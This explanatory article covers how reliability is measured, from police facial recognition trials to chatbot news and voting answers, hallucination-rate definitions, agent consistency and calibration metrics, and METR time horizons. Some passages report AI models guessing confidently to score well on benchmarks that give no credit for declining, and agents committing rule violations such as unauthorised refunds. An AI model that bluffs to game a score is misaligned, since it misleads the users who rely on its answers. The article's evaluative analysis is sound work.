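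British Transport Police began trialling live facial recognition in London stations in February 2026. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests resulting directly from the technology. *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (Российская газета, 2026), citing the Guardian, adds that the false match was the only alert in 18 deployments.

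| | Croydon | Railway stations |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Over 470,000 | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 |
| Watchlist | About 15,000 to 18,000 images in the 2026 sessions | Limited to people of interest to British Transport Police |
| Threshold | 0.64 in the 2026 sessions | 0.64 |
| Site | A high street that the Met classes as a crime hotspot | Station concourses |

The two trials had almost the same false alert rate per face, about 0.0002%, but nearly all the alerts in Croydon were correct and all those in the stations were wrong.

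Official records partly support the Croydon results. The Metropolitan Police log lists 12 sessions at North End, Croydon, between January and March 2026, half of the pilot's 24. These sessions account for 262,126 faces, 161 alerts, 89 arrests and the one false alert. The log lists 157 of the other 160 alerts as confirmed and three as true but unconfirmed, so the error count depends slightly on how officers classify people they did not identify with certainty. No action followed 57 of the 161 alerts. The pilot's other 84 arrests presumably came from the sessions in late 2025, which the 2026 log does not cover.

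The rail totals are less certain because they come from press reports rather than the force's own log. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives an earlier count that is consistent with these totals: over 330,000 faces scanned, no correct alerts and one false alert by June.

Much of the difference, which the threshold does not explain, may come from the watchlist. British Transport Police used only its own custody photographs, left out people wanted only by other forces, and concentrated on serious offences. A shorter list gives the system fewer people to find. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) allows a rough check because the force changed the size of its list between sessions in the same city centre. Two sessions in late 2025 with fewer than 3,000 images on the list produced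 about 2 alerts per 10,000 faces, and three in December with 8,700 to 9,300 images produced about 4 per 10,000.

The crowds differed too. Российская газета quotes Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras, as saying that results depend on the site, the time of day, the watchlist and how likely particular people are to pass. But the station crowd probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The Met's log includes sessions at or near King's Cross, Waterloo and London Bridge stations, which used the same threshold but the Met's own watchlist of nearly 18,000 or more. Those sessions produced 18 confirmed true alerts and 11 arrests from about 74,000 faces. At that rate, the rail trial would have produced about 120 true alerts.

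The remaining possibility is that the system missed people on the rail watchlist who walked past, perhaps because of the light or the position of the cameras. The results cannot rule this out. In August, British Transport Police extended the trial to November and added Underground stations, to see how the technology performs in a railway setting. Alert counts from the longer trial won't, on their own, show whether the system missed people on the list or none of them walked past.

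### How seeded tests measure missed matches

The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines a missed alert as a case where a person on the watchlist passes the camera and the system gives no alert. On a street, officers know who set off an alert, but not how many people on the watchlist passed without setting one off. Sensitivity counts those missed people in its denominator, so street data can't provide it. Sussex's "100 percent" would be the same however many people on the watchlist the system had missed.

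Testers avoid this problem by placing volunteers in the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from 2022 in which 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, walked past police cameras at three sites in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode and usually made ten walks. Staff scanned the badge on every walk, so the laboratory knew about all 3,988 times a volunteer passed.

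The laboratory ran the video through the software twice. In one run, the watchlist contained the volunteers' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images, so a volunteer who passed without an alert was a missed match. In the other, it contained only the custody images, so any alert on a volunteer was false. The false alert rate is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist, and the laboratory used this to estimate the rate for a list of 18,000.

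| Threshold | Volunteers' passes recognised | False alerts with 180,000 images | Estimated false alert rate with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the system missed about one in nine passes. A force could raise the threshold to reduce false alerts and announce a better headline figure, but the extra missed matches would never appear in its street data.

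These results do not describe the Met's system, which comes from a different supplier, NEC, and scores similarity on a different scale. They probably also overstate how well the software would perform on the street. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were sharp, well lit and taken the same day, while a wanted person's photograph may be years old. The laboratory also told volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and all the filming days were sunny. Some wanted people will hide their faces, which the laboratory deliberately left out of the test so that it could measure how well the software handles the faces the cameras capture.

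### Differences between ethnic groups

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people, which Big Brother Watch called disturbing. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's reply that the figure comes from "a very small sample size" and that the imbalance is not statistically significant.

Ten cases are few, but they carry some information. If false alerts are independent of each other, an exact 95% interval for the long-run share that involves black people runs from 44% to 97%. Whether that share is disproportionate depends on who walked past the cameras. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18 if half the crowd were black, and about one time in 2,400 if a quarter were. By this simple test, the Met's reply holds only if black people made up at least about 44% of the faces scanned. The force often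 sends the cameras to crime hotspots, so London's overall population is a poor guide to the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory notes that the make-up of the watchlist can also affect which groups get false alerts.

The risk to each person can be small even when the relative difference between groups is large. If a quarter of three million faces belonged to black people, eight false alerts among those faces would be a rate of about one in 94,000, compared with about one in 1.1 million for everyone else.

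The laboratory's test of Corsight's software shows how a difference between groups can become undetectable when there are few errors. At a lenient threshold of 40, with the full 180,000 images, the false alert rate was 7.0% for black volunteers, 3.3% for Asian volunteers and 0.3% for white volunteers, a gap far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 55, the rates were 0.54%, 0.10% and zero respectively, but there were only seven false alerts, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The laboratory says that seven is too few to reveal a difference. It still classes the system as equitable at that threshold, because a system can fail its criteria only if the difference is significant.

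According to a letter to a parliamentary committee, published by the UK Parliament, the laboratory's separate tests of the Met's software found "no statistically significant bias in terms of gender and ethnicity" at the settings police use. A test with very few false alerts can't establish that the software treats all groups alike, though many readers will take the finding to mean that. Such a test can show that false alerts are rare for every group, which matters most to a passer-by, but measuring the gap between groups requires either testing many more faces or setting the threshold low enough to produce more errors.

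Those seven false alerts also came from only three people. The averages for each group imply that one black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks past the cameras, presumably because she resembles someone in the custody images. She could learn very little about her own risk from an average over all passers-by.

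## Serious errors, minor errors and declined answers

A false alert rate counts a police conversation of under five minutes and the half-hour for which officers held Shaun Thompson as one error each. Accuracy figures likewise give a misspelt street name the same weight as a fatal drug dose. To judge whether a system is safe to rely on, people also need to know how severe its errors are and how often it declines to answer instead of guessing.

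### Expected harm

An evaluator can take severity into account by sorting errors into types, then multiplying how often each type occurs by what one such error costs. The sum is the expected harm per answer:

expected harm = *r*₁*c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + … + *r*ₖ*c*ₖ,

where each *r* is the share of answers with that type of error and each *c* is its average cost. The costs can be in pounds, hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for every type.

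Suppose a minor error costs 1 and a serious error costs 100. Two hypothetical systems each give 1,000 answers.

| Accuracy | Minor errors | Serious errors | Harm per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0 | 50 × 1 = 50 |
| 98% | 10 | 10 | 10 × 1 + 10 × 100 = 1,010 |

The more accurate system does about 20 times as much harm. The figure of 100 for a serious error is arbitrary, but the ranking doesn't depend much on it. Anyone who thinks a serious error is more than four times as bad as a minor one should prefer the system with 95% accuracy, so people can agree on which system is better without agreeing on exactly how much worse a serious error is. Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately for AI agents, since a few disastrous actions would barely change an average.

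When the ranking does depend on how much each kind of error counts, it is less clear who should decide that. A developer knows its system's errors best, but benefits from calling them minor. Professionals can judge how bad a wrong drug dose is for a typical patient, but the harm also depends on who reads the answer, since a pharmacist will probably notice the mistake and a worried parent may not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, describes basing penalties on real-world harm as impractical, because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users.

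An error may also harm someone who never used the system. When the BBC tested ChatGPT on a question about Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction a court had quashed after 38 years, the chatbot wrongly placed the start of Merseyside Police's new investigation after his exoneration. The force had begun it while the appeal was under way. The error does a reader little harm, but the BBC journalist who graded the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

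### News answers: 81%, 45% or 20%

Few published studies weight errors by severity. More often, researchers choose a threshold for what counts as a problem and report the share of answers that cross it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, gives results at several thresholds for the same set of answers. The EBU is an association of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part in the study.

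In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions chosen from those their audiences had asked. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added a slant. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

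| What counts as a problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% |
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant accuracy issue | 20% |
| A significant lack of context | 14% |

EBU (2025) led its press release with the 45% figure. The News International's headline, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, makes that figure sound like a rate of false reporting. But answers without a significant accuracy issue made up at least 25 of the 45 percentage points. The sourcing category included answers that cited no source, even if everything in them was true.

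Gemini also raised the average rate of significant issues from about 34% to 45%. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

The 20% figure is better for someone who only wants the facts. Broadcasters also have good reason to care about sourcing, because an assistant that attributes a false claim to them can damage their reputation. But they have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work and worry about losing visitors to AI assistants. Few people ask a chatbot to rely on a particular broadcaster, so the sourcing results may not hold for ordinary questions.

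The error rate also depended on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Some errors were easier to spot than others. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. Few readers would be misled by that, but an altered quotation looks just like a real one. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

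The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in one round and 237 in the other, that drop could be chance. The comparison may understate the progress, because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the earlier round and free versions in the later one.

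### Voting answers: 13.9% or 5.9%

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test seven AI services on questions that voters ask. The researchers copied the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered every candidate in 63 close races. They had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

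Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact, and that 5.9% were misleading enough that a voter who relied on them might miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or leave out a necessary step. If all of the misleading answers came from the 13.9%, about four in ten of the faulty answers could have caused someone to lose their vote.

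Across all question types, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. The 10.9% is not comparable with the 5.9% for voting questions, because the 5.9% counts only the worst errors, those that could mislead someone. The 10.9% also includes misleading claims that are not clear errors.

The severity of an error can depend on its direction. In one of the errors, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. This could cost people their vote if they had not already registered. A date that was too early would have done less harm in most cases, although someone who thought they had already missed it might have given up.

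The averages also hide large differences between services. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven services answered the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. Gardner, the nonprofit's founder, does not say in the announcement who graded the answers or how many were in the October sample, so readers can't judge the grading or calculate a margin of error.

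Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a story by NPR, the US public radio network. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an API, the connection that software developers use, instead of the website. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's responses through both routes and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI objected that "the experiment described" was unlike most voters' use of ChatGPT, but it was probably referring to a separate test in which NPR pressed chatbots to suggest candidates.

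### Correct, wrong and declined

When the researchers asked the voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who gets no deadline from a chatbot at least knows to look elsewhere, which is often better than getting the wrong date. But a service that fails to answer nearly a third of the time is not much use, and an error rate alone would not show this problem.

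News assistants have almost the opposite problem, because they rarely decline to answer. The EBU and BBC counted only 17 refusals (0.5%) across all 3,113 questions in their study, including some on local topics. They also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the chatbots' rate of false information nearly doubled. When a system stops declining questions, it can give more correct answers and more wrong ones, so it can look better to someone who sees only its accuracy and worse to someone who sees only its error rate.

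A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" lower an accuracy score by the same amount, so evaluators need to report the shares of all questions that a system answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that this way of scoring is one reason chatbots make things up. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on a test that gives no credit for declining, guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

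### A penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points away for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *m* points. A system that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *m*

if it answers. This is more than 0, the score for declining, only if *p* is greater than *m* / (1 + *m*). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence *t*, the evaluator sets *m* / (1 + *m*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

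*m* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

| Answer only if more than this confident (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy scoring) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty for a wrong answer is also the ratio of its harm to the benefit of a correct one, so the right penalty depends on the use. If a wrong answer about a medicine does 100 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a system should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. For a pub quiz question, where a wrong answer does almost no harm, it may as well guess.

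Kalai and colleagues respond to this by stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the system can take the penalty into account when it answers. They think stating the threshold matters more than choosing the ideal one. If evaluators keep the penalty secret, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, because a cautious model will win only if the penalty is harsh. If evaluators state it, one model could do best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a few specialised tests that reward caution will have little influence while most of the prominent ones reward guessing.

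The rule penalises every wrong answer to a question equally, so a date that is off by a day loses as many points as one that is off by a century. It also does not account for answers that are partly right or sensibly hedged, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A system can apply the threshold well only if its confidence matches how often it is right.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Benchmarks define the "hallucination rate" in different ways, so it is not always the share of answers that are false. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of particular things such as people and places, calculates the rate as a share of all questions. It checks each response against a description of its subject and sorts it as matching, hallucinated or declined.

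*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, calculates a hallucination rate from only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models taking the test are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

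The choice of denominator makes a large difference to the hallucination rate, even for the same responses. Two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, matched the description equally often on KGHaluBench, but Llama declined far more of the questions. The last two rows of the table show their hallucination rates recalculated with other denominators.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
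|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Declined | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Wrong, out of all questions (KGHaluBench) | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 49.0% | 95.9% |

Llama and Gemma are tied on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Llama would score 8.8 points per 100 questions and Gemma would score −19.9.

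Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. For example, system A might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, get 15 wrong and decline 5, while system B answers 40 correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. As a share of all questions, A has the lower hallucination rate (15% against 30%). By the AA-Omniscience definition, A has the higher rate, because it gave wrong answers to 15 of the 20 questions it didn't get right (75%), against 30 of 60 for B (50%). That definition measures how a system behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which is useful to a developer trying to reduce bluffing. But a member of the public who reads "75% hallucination rate" will probably think that three in four of A's answers are false, when fewer than one in six are.

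A low hallucination rate can also come from declining too many questions. On KGHaluBench, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a justified refusal as a correct answer. One of its tests consists of 100 questions for which the model has no supporting evidence, so the right response is always to decline. A program that refused every question would be 100% accurate on that test, with a hallucination rate of zero.

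### How many clean checks a very low rate requires

Sellers of AI tools for high-stakes work sometimes advertise that serious errors almost never happen. Pieces Technologies, which makes AI software for hospitals, advertised a rate of under 1 in 100,000. Even if no serious error occurs in a test, the true rate may be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one serious error.

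To find that limit, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sussex Police's 61 correct alerts were compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, because 3 / 61 is 4.9%. After 1,000 cases without an error, the limit is 0.3%, or 1 in 333. To support a claim of "under 1 in 100,000", a company needs about 300,000 checks without an error. If each check takes a reviewer two minutes, that is 10,000 hours of work, or more than five years for one full-time employee.

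If the checks find one serious error, the upper limit becomes about 4.7 / *n*, and the company needs about 474,000 checks. The company also needs more checks if reviewers miss errors. If they notice only 80% of serious errors, 300,000 checks without a detected error support a limit of only 1 in 80,000, and the company would need 375,000 to reach its target. As with any margin of error, the limit holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those the tool will be used on.

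Serious errors can therefore account for most of the expected harm without ever appearing in a test. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with 50 minor errors and no serious ones, and a serious error again counts as 100 minor ones. The measured harm is 50. But the rule of three allows for up to 3 serious errors per 1,000 answers, which would add 300, so the true harm could be as high as 350. Testers can find serious errors with far fewer checks by concentrating on cases where they expect them, such as patients with similar names or drugs with easily confused doses, but this doesn't measure how often those errors occur in ordinary use.

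## Consistency, calibration and repeated use

Someone who gives a system the same kind of work every week needs to know whether it will succeed again on a task it has handled before, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure. They also benefit if the system's stated confidence falls when it is likely to fail, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure that either.

### Two systems with 90% accuracy

Of the two billing chatbots with 90% accuracy, one failed on every question about solar panels and the other failed on a random tenth of questions. The table compares two systems like these, assuming that the second system's attempts at a task are independent.

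| | Fails the same tenth of tasks | Fails any task one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of eight successes in a row on a given task | 100% or 0%, depending on the task | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| Tasks on which most of three attempts succeed | 90% | 97.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. If a system succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its score for that task is

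(2*p* − 1)²,

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. The score is 1 when *p* is either 0 or 1, and 0 when each attempt is a coin flip. For the system that fails at random, it is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

Users can learn to work with the consistent system only if the failing tasks recur or have something recognisable in common, as questions about solar panels do. If the failing tasks look like all the others, a user who brings a new task each day cannot avoid them.

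Random failures are easier to deal with when checking takes little effort. A programmer with good automated tests can run the system again whenever its code fails one. Even without such tests, two attempts at the same task will both fail only 1% of the time, and another 18% of the time only one will fail, which may alert the user. Repeating a task on the consistent system never exposes an error.

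A system that failed every task would score 1.0 for consistency, so a high score is not evidence of good performance. The score also depends partly on accuracy. A system with overall accuracy *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)², so the lowest possible score is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

### Twelve metrics for AI agents

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose for AI agents, after surveying how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability.

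| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats or tool names change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
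| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

Each robustness metric is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under the disturbance / normal accuracy.

This metric too can be high for a poor system. An agent that stays at 40% when someone rewords its instructions scores 1.0, while one that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

For safety, an AI model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as an unauthorised change to a booking. A violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity. The score is

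safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score as the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores, because averaging it in would hide rare disasters. For example, suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the three dimensions and commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. If the average included safety, this agent would score about 0.85 overall, and so would an agent with the same other scores and no violations.

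Even the separate safety score can understate severe harm, since it counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. An operator who thinks deleting a customer database is a thousand times as bad as a minor mistake would need different weights.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. To measure it, researchers usually pair every correct answer with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

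Suppose three systems give the same answers to 100 questions. Each gets 76 of the 80 easy questions and 4 of the 20 hard ones right, for a total of 80 correct answers. The systems differ only in the confidence they attach to each group of answers.

| Confidence on easy answers | Confidence on hard answers | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
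| 95% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. The system that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The overconfident system in the last row does separate the two groups, but a user would have to learn that its "90%" means the answer is probably wrong.

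The Brier score in this framework is

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards both qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as their predictability score.

Good discrimination can be more useful than a few points of accuracy. Suppose a rival to the system in the middle row is 85% accurate but gives no indication of which answers are doubtful. A user has time to check 20 of the 100 answers, and checking an answer always reveals any error in it. With the middle-row system, which is less accurate, checking the 20 low-confidence answers leaves 4 errors. With the rival, the user has to choose 20 answers at random, which leaves 12 errors on average. Getting down to 4 would mean checking about 73 answers. The benefit depends on users acting on the confidence they see.

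### The test of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

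Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from sources such as server load. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its own confidence.

Over the 24 months that the models span, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose considerably. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA. The separate metrics moved very differently:

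- Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.
- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
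- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

A faulty answer key can distort measures of calibration as well as accuracy. Including the 24 flawed tasks made calibration look worse, because an agent that was confident and right appeared overconfident whenever the key was wrong.

I would put more weight on the separate metrics than on the overall score. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of that score, the same as the consistency of costs. The two systems with 90% accuracy differ by 0.36 on outcome consistency, but this would separate their overall scores by only 0.04. Another two ninths come from robustness to failing tools and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum. Some of the apparent plateau therefore comes from the formula.

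Five runs are also few for measuring consistency. The system that fails at random would score 0.71 on average with five runs, instead of its true 0.64, because a short series of attempts often contains only successes by luck. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow slice of what agents do, that they tried only one surrounding program per benchmark, and that the AI model judging safety makes mistakes.

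One objection is that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. The lower limit on outcome consistency partly supports this, since a system that is almost always right must also be consistent. But a 90% accurate system can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.64 to 1.0, so consistency can still vary widely at the accuracy levels where many people already use agents. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

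*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) builds on this work from the perspective of traditional reliability engineering. It argues that a reliability claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence for the exact version in use. When a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, some of the old evidence may no longer apply. The paper also recommends reporting how often a system succeeds on every one of several attempts. For the two systems above, the rates over eight attempts would be 90% and 43%.

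Unusually, they count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or asks a human. The second rule has the same weakness as a hallucination rate, since a system could score well by declining too often.

### Asking chatbots the same questions every day

People usually encounter inconsistency when a chatbot answers the same question differently on different days. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, measured this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, then graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual questions, while others concerned contested subjects such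 as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and communicates uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current.
- **Consistency:** whether the chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone words the question differently.
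- **Civic responsibility:** whether the answer is balanced and avoids amplifying misinformation.

The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims associated with the more sensitive ones. They were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, a trade-press article that puts the number of models at five, has a much harsher headline than these findings support.

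Consistency can conflict with timeliness. If the government changes a benefit rate on a Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's answer is consistent but wrong. Graders therefore have to know when each fact changed before they can count a changed answer as a fault. Daily testing makes this possible and also shows how long a chatbot's answers take to reflect a change.

Repeated testing catches errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one day in ten, at random, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer. A tester who asks every day for 70 days has less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing only correct answers. But asking the same 22 questions 70 times gives only a rough guide to how well the chatbots answer civic questions in general.

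Other British testing suggests the same. The Open Data Institute (ODI) built a benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, from questions about public services. The institute's director of research, Elena Simperl, said developers needed to address the "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems if public services were to use them safely.

### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80%

One of the best-known measures of AI progress depends on how much reliability the evaluator requires. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, publishes time horizons, which measure the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long a human expert would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the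 tasks they complete.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. They run the agent six times on every task, then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the 50% horizon and *b* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

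chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ).

The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which this chance is 80%. METR's published figures for models released between August 2025 and April 2026 include these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 32 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
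| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Probably at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

A journalist could truthfully report Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as 16 hours or 3 hours, depending on the success rate required. The required rate can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50% success rate but a slightly shorter one at 80%, though the difference at 80% is small enough to be noise.

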